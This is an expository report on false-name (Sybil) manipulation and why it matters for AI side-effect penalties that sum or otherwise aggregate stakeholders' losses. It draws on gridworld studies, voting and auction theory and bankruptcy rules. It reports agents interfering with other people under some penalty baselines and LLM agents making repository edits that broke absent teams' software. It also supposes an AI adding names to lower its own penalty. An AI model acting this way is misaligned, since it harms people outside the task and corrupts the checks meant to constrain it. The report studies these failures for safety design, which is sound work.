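# False-name manipulation and Sybil-proofness: what they imply for AI penalties that count stakeholders

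## Penalties for harming others, and agents who appear under several names

False-name manipulation means taking part in a vote, an auction or another collective procedure under several identities to get a better result. For example, a restaurant owner might rate the restaurant from five e-mail accounts. A rule is false-name-proof, or Sybil-proof, if nobody can gain this way. Economists and computer scientists have worked on such rules since about 2000, mostly for auctions and voting. The problem also arises in AI safety, because some researchers have proposed that an AI system should weigh the losses its actions cause to each person around it. The total of these losses depends on how many people there appear to be, and one person can sometimes appear as several.

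### Side-effect penalties and their baselines

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes the reward and nearly always leaves something out. Reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly and it will walk through the vase on the shortest path. A side-effect penalty subtracts an amount for damage of this sort, so that the designer need not list every vase in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the reward at each step as

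$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The designer measures side effects against the baseline state $s'_{t+1}$. The function $d$ gives the distance between $s_{t+1}$ and $s'_{t+1}$, and the weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that distance. With a sensible $\beta$, the agent still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette far exceeds the penalty for the broken eggs. It does not walk into the vase to save a moment, because the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the reward for the time saved.

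The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every irreversible change, including changes that other people make. In a sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built as a gridworld (a small world of squares), this gave the agent a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. They also tried comparing the world with one in which the agent had done nothing from the start. That removed the incentive to interfere, but an agent with the task of saving a vase from the end of a belt now collected its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the do-nothing world. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive too, provided the designer projects both branches forward to catch delayed damage.

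In that paper $d$ measures only which states the agent itself can still reach. It leaves out everyone else's interests, which can matter a good deal. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, built a gridworld where a person is trapped in a vat on the agent's shortcut. With only the task reward, the agent smashed the vat in passing, freeing the person, and the rescue rate late in training was 98.7%. Adding a penalty for environmental side effects cut the rate to 0.3%, because the agent avoided breaking the vat. Adding a further term for the trapped person's situation raised it to 99.8%.

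A penalty that covers stakeholders, meaning the people or other agents whose losses the designer wants the AI to take into account, has this general form:

$$r_{\text{task}} - \beta \cdot A(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n), \qquad \ell_i = \max\big(V_i(\text{baseline}) - V_i(\text{outcome}),\, 0\big)$$

$V_i$ is how well off stakeholder $i$ is, $\ell_i$ is that stakeholder's loss, which is never negative, and $A$ is the aggregator, the formula that turns a list of losses into one number. The form combines Krakovna and colleagues' weight and baseline with a list of other agents from a separate line of work.

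### Putting other agents into the reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, consider one AI agent that learns while everybody else follows fixed habits. In the basic version the AI finishes its task first, and the others then act in whatever state $s'$ it leaves behind. On reaching that final state the AI receives

$$\alpha_1 \cdot r_1 + \gamma \cdot \alpha_2 \cdot F(s')$$

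where $r_1$ is its own task reward and $\gamma$ is the usual discount on later reward. The two $\alpha$s, which the researchers call caring coefficients, set how much the AI's own reward and other agents' prospects count. With $\alpha_2 = 0$ the AI ignores everyone else. The simplest choice for $F$ is

$$F(s') = \sum_{V} P(V) \cdot V(s')$$

A value function $V$ gives the total reward that some agent can expect from each state onward. The AI does not know which value functions are correct, so it assigns a probability $P(V)$ to each candidate. Alamdari and colleagues point out that this list of candidates need not determine how many agents there are. Each $V$ may belong to a different agent, or all of them may be guesses about a single agent's value function.

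This $F$ rewards help as well as punishing harm. To keep only the punishment, they replace $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the initial state and serves as the baseline. Lifting somebody above the starting point then earns the AI nothing, though it can still do harm and make up for it afterwards. A line of algebra shows that this is a stakeholder penalty in the sense above:

$$\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'), V(s_0)) = \sum_V P(V)\,V(s_0) - \sum_V P(V)\max(V(s_0) - V(s'),\, 0)$$

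Nothing the AI does changes the first sum on the right (leaving discounting aside), and the second is a probability-weighted sum of losses.

When the AI can tell the others apart, each agent $i$ gets its own coefficient, and the extra term becomes

$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij}) \cdot V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

where $V^{(i)}_j$ is the $j$-th guess about agent $i$. A worst-off version puts a minimum over $i$ in place of the outer sum, so that only the agent with the lowest weighted prospects counts. Other aggregators are possible, and they respond to extra names quite differently.

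A garden example shows how the coefficients change an AI's behavior. Three agents walk to an exit and lose 1 point per step. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if somebody walks through it. An AI with a coefficient of 0 for the owner walks through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it walks around. At 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, later attached coefficients to whole subgroups as well, and suggested using a voting method to combine the value functions of a subgroup's members. A penalty that used voting in this way would also take on voting's vulnerability to false names.

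### Two tests, five years apart

There is still little evidence that such terms work. The clearest early figures come from the 2021 preprint, which uses a gridworld where two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to make a box and leave. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1, and never getting the key reduces it by 100. The agents move at the same time. One follows a fixed script, and the other is a learning AI that receives its own reward plus $\alpha_2$ times the scripted agent's reward.

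| Weight on the other agent ($\alpha_2$) | AI's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

An AI that gives the other agent's losses no weight leaves with the key. Returning it takes one extra step and saves the other agent 90 points, so a weight of 1/90, about 0.011, is enough to make the AI return it. Above a weight of 1, the AI lets the other agent use the key first, which shifts 8 points of waiting from the other agent to the AI with no overall gain.

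This is a small demonstration with two agents, one of them scripted. The formula in this run also gave credit for gains, so the run tests considerateness in general more than a loss-only penalty. The conference version, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), added a kitchen example in which the next cook has a peanut allergy. An AI that valued the kitchen only for its own future use cleaned up in one step and left the cook unable to work. An AI that used the cook's value function took two steps and disinfected the kitchen.

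*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) tested pairs of language-model agents in a shared code repository, a setting closer to how people now use AI. Each agent owned some files, and a reviewer normally handled changes to anybody else's. When the reviewer became unavailable, agents started editing their own files as favours to each other. On "trap" tasks, the obvious edit broke the software of a team that had no agent present, although a more careful edit would have served the requester just as well. The researchers then added a harm penalty that took 10 points from each agent for every absent team's test that failed. The agents saw a running record of the points they had lost.

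With the penalty, the share of trap-task favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, as did the requesters' success rate. Over the 200 tasks in each condition, there were 68 harmful favours without the penalty and 34 with it. This is a respectable reduction, but it comes from one model and 20 runs of ten tasks. The penalty was a scoring rule in the prompt plus feedback, with no training on it, and the record of broken tests may have caused part of the reduction even without the points. The penalty is counted per failing test, so a team that split one test into two would double its weight.

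### Names and controllers

In these set-ups, the list of affected parties is given. Alamdari and colleagues also assume that the other agents follow fixed policies, which rules out an agent entering itself on the list twice. They leave open how to obtain realistic value functions, but mention observing the environment, simulation and crowdsourcing. In crowdsourcing, at least, one person can easily take part under several names.

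A name is an identity that the penalty or voting rule counts, such as an account, a database record or a figure that a camera has picked out. A controller is the one agent behind one or more names. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002), which extends conference papers from 1999 and 2000, formalised this distinction for internet auctions. In its model, each bidder privately holds a set of identifiers, such as e-mail addresses, and no two bidders share any. A bidder can therefore pose as several people but cannot impersonate another bidder, and the auctioneer cannot tell who holds which identifiers.

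An auction is false-name-proof if every bidder does best, whatever the others do, by bidding honestly under one identifier and leaving the rest of their identifiers unused. This implies strategy-proofness, meaning nobody gains by misreporting preferences, and participation, meaning nobody ends up worse off by joining than by staying away.

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. Such a network may give the same job to several machines in case one of them is hostile, but this precaution fails if a single machine poses as all of them. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, these attacks remain possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Making every identity solve a computational puzzle helps, but an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten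 participants.

Security engineers mostly try to limit how many names a person can use. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) observe in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that this may be enough against a spammer, who needs a great many accounts, but that a person can profit in a vote or an auction from just a few. Mechanism design, the part of game theory concerned with writing rules for self-interested participants, accepts that extra names will exist and looks for rules under which they bring no gain. In voting and auctions, those rules have serious drawbacks.

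Applying these ideas to AI penalties is so far an analogy. Auction and voting rules work on what people submit, whereas an AI may detect stakeholders without asking them anything, a duplicate may be a clerical error, and the AI may itself control some of the names. Still, a penalty that adds up weighted rewards is sensitive to counting, because an agent listed twice at weight 0.6 counts the same as an agent listed once at 1.2. The key-sharing experiment can be used to illustrate this. If the agent is listed once at 0.6, it gets the key back as the AI leaves and ends with −33. If it is listed twice, its combined weight passes the threshold of 1, so the AI waits and the agent ends with −25. The second name saves the agent 8 steps at the AI's expense. These results are calculated from the thresholds published by Alamdari and colleagues, who did not test duplicate names.

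### Ana, Ben and Chen

A smaller invented case makes it easier to compare rules. A robot has to drill in an apartment building. Drilling at night harms Ana by 6, while drilling by day harms Ben and Chen by 4 each. The baseline is no drilling, and the task reward is the same at either time, so only the penalty determines when the robot drills.

| | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Chen's loss | Sum, Ana listed once | Sum, Ana listed twice |
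|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work at night | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Work by day | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

When the register lists each resident once, the robot works at night. Suppose it instead lists Ana twice, with her full loss on each record. This is replication; in partition, the two records would split her loss, say 3 on each. The night total doubles to 12, so the robot works by day. Ana is better off by 6, Ben and Chen are each worse off by 4, and the real loss in the building rises from 6 to 8. If night work earned extra task reward, the duplicate would change the robot's choice only if that extra were less than $4\beta$.

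Neither record misstates Ana's loss from the noise. If residents reported their own losses, a plain sum would not be strategy-proof even without false names, because Ana could get the same result by claiming a loss of 9 under one name. In this example, the robot therefore measures every loss correctly and gets only the number of people wrong.

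## How each way of adding up losses responds to extra names

A list of stakeholders can contain errors other than duplicate records like Ana's, and losses can be combined in ways other than summing. Some aggregators are unaffected by duplicates but fail badly when one person's loss is split across several records.

### Four kinds of extra name

Replication can happen when the landlord renews Ana's lease and opens a new record without closing the old one. Partition can happen when her loss has two parts. For example, night drilling might disrupt both her sleep and her work, because she records audiobooks at home at night. If the register has one record for Ana the tenant and another for her business, each with a loss of 3, the total is correct, but neither record shows her full loss of 6.

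An invented stakeholder is a name with nobody behind it. For example, someone lists a tenant called Dora in an empty apartment, with a loss of 5 from night drilling. A real newcomer is a person who belongs on the list, such as Dev, who moves into that apartment and would lose 5. Either way, the night total becomes 11 against 8 for the day, so a robot that adds up losses drills by day. This is the right choice if Dev lives there, but if the extra name is Dora, Ben and Chen lose 8 to spare Ana a loss of 6.

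The losses on the list are the same in both cases, so no formula that takes only those losses as input can tell Dora from Dev. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved a similar result about evidence. Systems built from several AI agents often pool the agents' reports, and Bara showed that identical reports can be copies of one source or independent confirmations, and that the reports alone do not in general settle which. The mistake is expensive. When Bara raised the number of reports drawn from a single source from 1 to 32 and pooled them as if they were independent, the share of cases in which the pooled estimate's stated range contained the truth fell from 94.0% to 26.3%. The parallel with losses is only partial, because a repeated report adds no evidence, whereas two people who each lose 4 really do lose 8 between them. (A running copy of an AI system might count as a newcomer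 too, if it has interests of its own.)

Definitions from the false-name literature do not always cover invented stakeholders. In *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), every identity belongs to exactly one "principal", and an identity is a Sybil if its principal also controls another. Both of Ana's records are Sybils by this definition, including the original. Dora may not be, because the landlord controls only one name if the landlord has no other record. This gap is tolerable in an auction, since whoever controls a name also pays its bids. A penalty has to take account of both who controls a name and whose loss it records, and Dora's name records nobody's loss.

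Replication and partition also call for different defences. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, tested a method that groups suppliers of a model's training data by how alike their data look, then divides credit among them. Against near-duplicates, a well-chosen similarity threshold cut the cheating supplier's credit from 1.25 to 0.97 times the honest amount. No threshold helped against a supplier who split a dataset among several names, and one setting raised that supplier's credit to 1.84 times the honest amount, which was worse than having no defence.

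### Six aggregators in the apartment building

The table shows how six aggregators respond to replication and partition. The arithmetic is this report's own. Each cell gives the night penalty, the day penalty and the time a robot would choose if it had no other reason to prefer either. The average includes every name on the register, harmed or not.

| Aggregator | Ana listed once (6) | Ana replicated (6 and 6) | Ana partitioned (3 and 3) |
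|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 vs 8: night | 12 vs 8: day | 6 vs 8: night |
| Average | 2 vs 2.67: night | 3 vs 2: day | 1.5 vs 2: night |
| Maximum | 6 vs 4: day | 6 vs 4: day | 3 vs 4: night |
| Sum of squares | 36 vs 32: day | 72 vs 32: day | 18 vs 32: night |
| Head count of the harmed | 1 vs 2: night | 2 vs 2: tie | 2 vs 2: tie |
| Is anyone harmed at all? | 1 vs 1: tie | 1 vs 1: tie | 1 vs 1: tie |

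Replication doesn't change the maximum, because repeating a number on a list leaves the largest one the same. Partition, however, splits Ana's 6 into two 3s, and the robot switches to night work. The robot makes the same switch under the sum of squares, because Ana's 36 falls to 18. Ana would never choose this partition herself, but it benefits Ben, Chen and anybody else who wants the drilling done at night. It could also happen innocently if the building's software files lost sleep and lost work separately.

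Ben and Chen could reach the same outcome by merging, the reverse of a partition. If they register as one household with a loss of 8, the day maximum doubles from 4 to 8 and the day sum of squares rises from 32 to 64. Both aggregators then pick night, even though neither man has misstated anything about the noise.

The average picks the same option as the sum in every column, since each option's total is divided by the same number of names. But partition lowers the night penalty from 2 to 1.5 without changing anybody's loss, which matters once the penalty is weighed against task reward. Adding names that lose nothing dilutes the average in the same way. An average over only the harmed names would behave here like the maximum.

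With the head count, the size of a loss has no effect, so each extra record counts as much as a person. Two records for Ana produce a tie, and a third would move the drilling to the day. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) worked through the matching case for rewards in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*. A prize of 10 is split equally among all identities present, and three others have already joined. A player who pays 0.1 per identity nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. If the prize is instead divided in proportion to what each identity puts in, nobody gains from extra identities, even when they are free.

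Researchers who want a penalty to reflect how unevenly harm falls tend to choose something between the average and the maximum. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) argues for "malfare", a measure of overall harm that the paper's axioms restrict to power means with exponent $p \ge 1$. A power mean raises each loss to the power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. It equals the average when $p=1$, ranks the options here as the sum of squares does when $p=2$, and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows.

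A second record for Ana can change the robot's decision under every member of this family. When the list is correct, the robot compares $6^p$ with $2 \cdot 4^p$ and prefers night if $p$ is below about 1.71. Replicating Ana changes the comparison to $2 \cdot 6^p$ against $2 \cdot 4^p$, so the robot always works by day. Partitioning her changes it to $2 \cdot 3^p$ against $2 \cdot 4^p$, so the robot always works at night. Replication therefore changes the decision when $p$ is below the threshold, and partition changes it when $p$ is above. At the threshold, the correct list gives a tie, which either fault would break.

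Alamdari and colleagues suggested another compromise, the generalized Gini function, which gives more weight to agents who are worse off. If the largest loss has a weight of 1 and the next a weight of 0.4, for example, night scores 6 and day 5.6, so the robot works by day. Replication raises the night score to 8.4. Partition lowers it to 4.2, so the robot works at night instead.

Their worst-case version uses only the least favourable value function that has a positive probability. Adding copies of an existing value function doesn't change the penalty, but adding a single invented one can, however improbable it is. If the AI gives a tiny probability to a resident whom day drilling would ruin, that resident alone determines the day penalty.

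### Why the penalty should not move in either direction

In an auction or a contest for a reward, each participant wants more for itself, so a designer can require that extra names never bring a participant more. With a penalty, some parties want it higher and others want it lower. Ana gains if extra names raise the penalty on night drilling, while an AI that collects more task reward by drilling at night gains if they lower it.

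Let $P$ be the penalty on an act with the correct list and $P'$ the penalty after somebody has added names. The designer needs $P' \le P$ so that bystanders like Ana gain nothing by adding names, and $P' \ge P$ so that the AI gains nothing. If either might tamper with the list, the designer needs $P' = P$, which is why invariance is the right thing to demand. A designer who can keep the AI away from the list needs only the first condition, which is much easier to meet. The sum of squares, for example, never rises under partition.

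The claims literature has the same two-sided structure. It covers how to divide a bankrupt firm's remaining money, the estate, among creditors whose claims exceed it. A creditor might split one claim into several, or several creditors might merge theirs. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026), the requirement that neither move be profitable goes back to O'Neill in 1982, who already allowed for fictitious creditors. If neither splitting nor merging can raise the combined award, neither can change it.

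### Partition allows only the plain sum

Suppose a penalty has the form

$$P = f(\ell_1) + f(\ell_2) + \dots + f(\ell_n)$$

where $f$ converts each loss into a contribution. The sum has $f(x)=x$, the sum of squares has $f(x)=x^2$, and the head count has $f(x)=1$ for any positive loss. The following result, worked out here, shows which functions $f$ survive partition.

1. Somebody divides a loss of $x+y$ into two records of $x$ and $y$. Everyone else's contribution stays the same, so the penalty stays the same only if $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$. This has to hold for all losses $x$ and $y$.
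2. Setting both losses to zero gives $f(0) = 2f(0)$, so $f(0)=0$.
3. Cutting a loss into $n$ equal parts gives $f(x) = n \cdot f(x/n)$. Putting parts together again then shows that $f(q) = q \cdot f(1)$ for every fraction $q$.
4. Assume that $f$ never falls when a loss grows. Any loss $x$ lies between two fractions that can be as close together as one likes, so $f(x)$ lies between their values, and $f(x) = x \cdot f(1)$.

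So $f$ must be linear, and the penalty is the plain sum times a constant. The equation in step 1 is Cauchy's functional equation, and the assumption in step 4 excludes extremely irregular solutions that nobody would use as a penalty. If the register records losses in whole cents, the proof doesn't need that assumption.

Linear penalties still fail under replication, because a second copy of Ana's record adds another $6 \cdot f(1)$. No other $f$ avoids this, since a copy adds nothing only if $f(x) = 2f(x)$ for every $x$, which makes $f$ zero everywhere and removes the penalty.

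The shape of a non-linear $f$ determines who can exploit it. Splitting a loss across several names lowers the penalty if $f$ squares losses and raises it if $f$ takes square roots. With square roots, the penalty for night drilling is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$, against $2\sqrt{4} = 4$ for the day. If Ana's loss appears as three records of 2, the night penalty becomes $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$ and the robot works by day. With some functions, a split can either raise or lower the penalty. Suppose the penalty counts only names with a loss of at least 3, treating smaller losses as a nuisance. Listing Ana's loss as two records of 3 doubles her contribution from 1 to 2, and listing it as three records of 2 removes it.

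### The same equation in bankruptcy and Bitcoin

Theorems about division rules support a similar conclusion. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) gives an example in which three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3 from an estate of 6. The proportional rule pays everyone the same fraction of their claim. The constrained equal awards rule pays everyone the same amount, up to the size of their claim. The constrained equal losses rule makes everyone fall short by the same amount, except that no award goes below zero. The table below, worked out here from their example, shows what happens when creditor 2 splits a claim of 3 into two claims of 1.5, and when creditors 1 and 2 merge into one claimant with a claim of 4.

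| Rule | Creditor 2, one claim | Creditor 2, two claims | Creditors 1 and 2, separate | Creditors 1 and 2, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2.57 | 2.57 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Equal awards | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Equal losses | 2.67 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 3.50 |

The equal-awards rule encourages splitting, and the equal-losses rule encourages merging. The ancient Talmud rule combines the two. Zumer and colleagues report that it resists merging when the estate covers less than half of all claims and resists splitting when the estate covers more. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) ties both kinds of resistance to the shape of a function, much as with $f$ above. In the symmetric family of rules it studies, a superadditive function (one whose value for a whole is at least the total for its parts) prevents gains from splitting, and a subadditive function prevents gains from merging.

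Ju and colleagues proved that, with at least three potential claimants, splitting and merging leave a group's combined award unchanged if and only if each award is additive in the claim when total claims and the estate are held fixed. This additivity is the equation from step 1. If the rule must also pay out the whole estate and satisfy a mild boundedness condition, which serves the same purpose as the assumption in step 4, only the proportional rule is left. The theorem concerns shares of a fixed estate, so it does not imply the result about penalties, but the same equation, under similar conditions, gives linear formulas in both settings.

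Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, reached the proportional rule from a different problem. Bitcoin rewards miners, the computers that maintain its ledger, and a miner can open as many accounts as it likes. The paper shows that payment in proportion to computing power is the only rule that treats accounts alike, pays out the whole reward, gives no benefit for splitting computing power among accounts and satisfies a weak condition against pooling it.

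The proof divides a large miner into accounts of one unit each, which must all receive the same amount. If the large miner received more than its units would get separately, the units would gain by pooling. If it received less, it would gain by splitting. Preventing gains from splitting does not by itself make payment proportional to computing power, because a rule that pays in proportion to the square of computing power also prevents such gains. Suppose two miners have 2 units each. Under the square rule, a miner that splits into 1 and 1 lowers its share from 50% to about 33%, but two separate one-unit miners would gain by pooling. If payment is instead proportional to the square root, the same split raises the share from 50% to about 59%.

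The Shapley value is well regarded on other grounds, but it can reward both splitting into several names and merging into one. It divides a joint gain by averaging what each participant adds across all possible groups. Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows*, applied it to networks in which each player owns a link and the players share the revenue from whatever the network carries. In one network, a player who splits a link in two raises its payoff from 1/30 to 1/21. In another, two players who each receive 1/6 would receive 1/2 in total if they merged.

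All of these results about splitting assume that the total being split stays the same. Chen and colleagues assume that a miner's accounts together hold no more computing power than the miner has, and creditors who split a claim do not increase it. The assumption is reasonable for miners because computing power is scarce. But the same loss can be recorded more than once, so two records could each show all of the noise in Ana's apartment. Once the total can grow, the proportional rule fails as well. In the bankruptcy example, a creditor who manages to file the same claim of 3 twice raises the award from 2.57 to 3.60.

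### Surviving both replication and partition

Partition does not change the sum, and replication does not change the maximum. The next result, also worked out here, shows that no useful formula is unaffected by both.

Suppose a penalty, which need not be a sum, depends only on the list of positive losses, so that the order of the names and the presence of unharmed people make no difference. Suppose also that neither replication nor partition ever changes it. In the apartment building, the night list contains only Ana's 6. Partition can split this into 2, 2 and 2, and reversing replication removes the copies, leaving a single 2. The day list is 4 and 4. Removing the copy leaves a single 4, partition splits it into 2 and 2, and removing the copy again leaves a single 2. Since no step changes the penalty, night and day drilling must have the same penalty.

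This works for any two lists. Cut every loss on both into equal units, delete the duplicates, and each list shrinks to a single unit. A common unit always exists when the register records losses in cents or in points. If losses can be any real numbers, a different route is needed:

1. Partition in reverse merges a whole list into one name with the total loss $T$.
2. Choose any amount $x$ smaller than $T$, and split the name into $x$ and $T-x$.
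3. Copy the record of $x$, then merge everything again. The total is now $T+x$.

The penalty for a total of $T$ therefore equals the penalty for any total between $T$ and $2T$. (The endpoint $2T$ follows from copying the merged name.) Repeating the steps extends this to every larger total, so all non-empty lists have the same penalty. A sensible penalty also never falls when a loss grows, but this adds only that the penalty for harming somebody is at least as large as the penalty for harming nobody. So the penalty can depend only on whether anyone is harmed, which resembles the unanimity rule in voting.

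The closest published parallel is about measuring inequality. Commentators have cited a Gini coefficient of 0.88 to compare Bitcoin's wealth distribution with North Korea's, but that figure is unreliable if one owner can hold many accounts. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) proves that only measures that depend on total wealth alone stay the same when people spread their wealth over several accounts, and such measures cannot detect inequality. It also proves that if the measure must also stay the same when the entire population is duplicated, it has to be constant.

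The penalty result differs from the theorem of Yaish and colleagues in two ways. It allows one person's record to be copied alone, which is the realistic error in a register, and it does not require continuity. Their theorem assumes that a measure changes without jumps. A penalty that depends only on whether anyone is harmed jumps as soon as the first loss rises above zero, so their theorem excludes it but the result here does not.

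Such a penalty is of little use because it is the same for waking Ana briefly as for making the building uninhabitable, and it gives no guidance when every option harms somebody. It also doesn't resist invented names. If all the residents are away on Sunday, drilling then harms nobody and carries no penalty, but adding one invented Sunday resident gives that option the same penalty as the others. A penalty that invented names could never affect would have to be the same for an empty list as for any other, so it would ignore Dev as well as Dora.

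Replication alone is also hard to resist if the penalty depends only on losses. A designer might delete repeated values before adding, but Ben and Chen would then count as one person with a loss of 4, and the robot would drill by day. Ana could still evade the rule by registering once with a loss of 6 and once with a loss of 5.9.

Yaish and colleagues suggest relaxing the demand, for example by allowing only a limited number of extra identities. If nobody's loss can appear under more than $k$ names, the largest effects on one stakeholder's contribution to the penalty are as follows.

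| Aggregator | Replication, up to $k$ names | Partition, up to $k$ names |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | multiplies by $k$ | no change |
| Maximum | no change | divides by $k$ |
| Sum of squares | multiplies by $k$ | divides by $k$ |
| Head count of the harmed | multiplies by $k$ | multiplies by $k$ |

With a limit of two names, replication can at most double what Ana's loss adds to a sum, and partition can at most halve a maximum that her loss determines. Any error they cause makes the sum too high, which helps a bystander who wants to block an action, or the maximum too low, which helps an AI that wants to go ahead.

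## What voting theory proves about free extra names

Partition is impossible in an ordinary vote, because a ballot has no size to divide. But a voter with extra names can cast copies of their own ballot or ballots that differ from it. Most of the theory assumes that extra names are free and unlimited. Under those assumptions, very few voting rules are false-name-proof, and most of those make poor use of the votes.

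### Majority rule and the random dictator

Suppose the residents vote on when the robot should drill. Ana wants day work, Ben and Chen want night work, and the majority decides. Night wins 2 to 1. If Ana registers two more names and votes for day work under all three, day wins 3 to 2. Conitzer and Yokoo use the same numbers to show that majority rule is not false-name-proof. The trick works in an election of any size, since a voter with enough names can outvote everybody else.

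Without extra names, nobody gains under majority rule between two options by voting for the one they like less. If every voter gets 1 when their side wins and 0 when it loses, the rule also maximizes the voters' total payoff.

Some real polls have been vulnerable to false-name voting. The organisers of the "New Seven Wonders of the World" election let anybody with an e-mail address vote online. They also sold additional votes, but getting a second e-mail address was a much cheaper way to vote again.

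The "random dictator" rule draws one ballot at random and follows it. In an ordinary election this rule is strategy-proof, because a voter whose ballot is drawn gets exactly what the ballot asks for. Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when voters can have any preferences over three or more options, strategy-proof rules that use chance can do little more than draw a ballot this way or hold a majority vote between two randomly drawn options. But the random dictator rule rewards false names, because each extra name adds a ballot to the draw. Ana's chance of getting day work is 1 in 3 with one name, 3 in 5 with three names, and about 90% with nineteen.

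A coin flip that ignores the votes is false-name-proof, but only because nobody has a reason to vote even once.

### The unanimity rule for two options

The unanimity rule does slightly better than the coin. An option wins if at least one vote is cast and every vote is for that option. Otherwise a fair coin decides. The table gives the chance that day work wins, depending on how other people vote and what Ana does.

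| Other people's votes | Ana stays away | One vote for day | Several votes for day | One vote each way, under two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for night | 50% or 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| For night only | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| For both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If nobody else votes for night, one honest vote from Ana makes day work certain. If she stays away, the chance of day work is 50% when nobody else votes and 100% when somebody has voted for day. If everyone else votes for night, her first vote forces the coin flip and a second changes nothing. If both options have votes from other people, the coin decides whatever she does. So one honest vote is always at least as good for her as anything else.

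The drawback is that the size of a majority has no effect. If 100 residents want day work and one wants night work, day wins only 50% of the time. The rule uses the votes only when everybody agrees, which almost never happens in a large group. If each voter independently has a 90% chance of preferring day work, ten voters all choose day about 35% of the time, and fifty voters do so about 0.5% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, note that the rule becomes completely unresponsive as the number of voters grows, and found that even a small cost for each extra vote makes much better rules possible.

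### Conitzer's theorem

With three or more options, the result is worse. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, looked at rules that may use chance and that take no account of which name cast which ballot. He called such a rule anonymity-proof if it satisfies participation and is false-name-proof, even against extra ballots that differ from the voter's own. He then asked which anonymity-proof rules are also neutral, meaning that they treat all options alike. The answer is exactly the rules of the following form:

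1. With some fixed probability $k$, between 0 and 1, the rule picks an option at random and ignores the votes.
2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote ranks the same one of the two higher, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between the two.

The designer can choose only $k$, and the votes have the most influence when $k$ is 0. Even then they have little. Suppose there are ten options and a thousand voters rank them identically. Their favourite can win only if the draw includes it, so its chance is 2 in 10, compared with 1 in 10 in a plain lottery. If a single voter with exactly the opposite ranking joins in, every possible pair is in dispute and each option's chance becomes 1 in 10, the same as if nobody had voted.

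Drawing a pair of options first avoids a problem with a simpler rule, which picks the favourite if all voters share one and otherwise holds a lottery over all the options. Under that rule, voting can leave a person worse off than staying away, as a small example worked out for this report shows. Suppose the robot could also work at weekends, and Ben values night work at 10, weekend work at 9 and day work at 0. Chen, the only other voter, votes for weekends. If Ben stays away, weekend work wins and he gets 9. If he votes honestly for night work, the two disagree, the lottery includes day work, and he can expect only about 6.3. The simpler rule therefore fails participation. When the rule has drawn a pair in advance, a vote can only move the result toward whichever of the two the voter prefers.

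### Why a repeated ballot changes nothing

These results rest on a short argument that Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) give for rules without chance in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*. Voters rank the options with no ties, and the rule must work for any number of voters. They assume only participation and a mild form of false-name-proofness, under which no voter gains by repeating their own ballot.

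1. Ana has voted, and the outcome is $X$. Somebody then casts a second ballot identical to hers, and the outcome is $Y$.
2. If the second ballot is Ana's own, false-name-proofness applies. She must like $X$ at least as much as $Y$, or the extra name would have paid off.
3. If the second ballot comes from a real newcomer who shares Ana's ranking, participation applies. The newcomer must like $Y$ at least as much as $X$, or would have done better to stay away.
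4. The two rankings are the same and contain no ties, so $X$ and $Y$ are the same option.

The rule gets the same input whether a second identical ballot comes from Ana or from a newcomer, so it has to satisfy both requirements, which it can do only by giving the ballot no effect.

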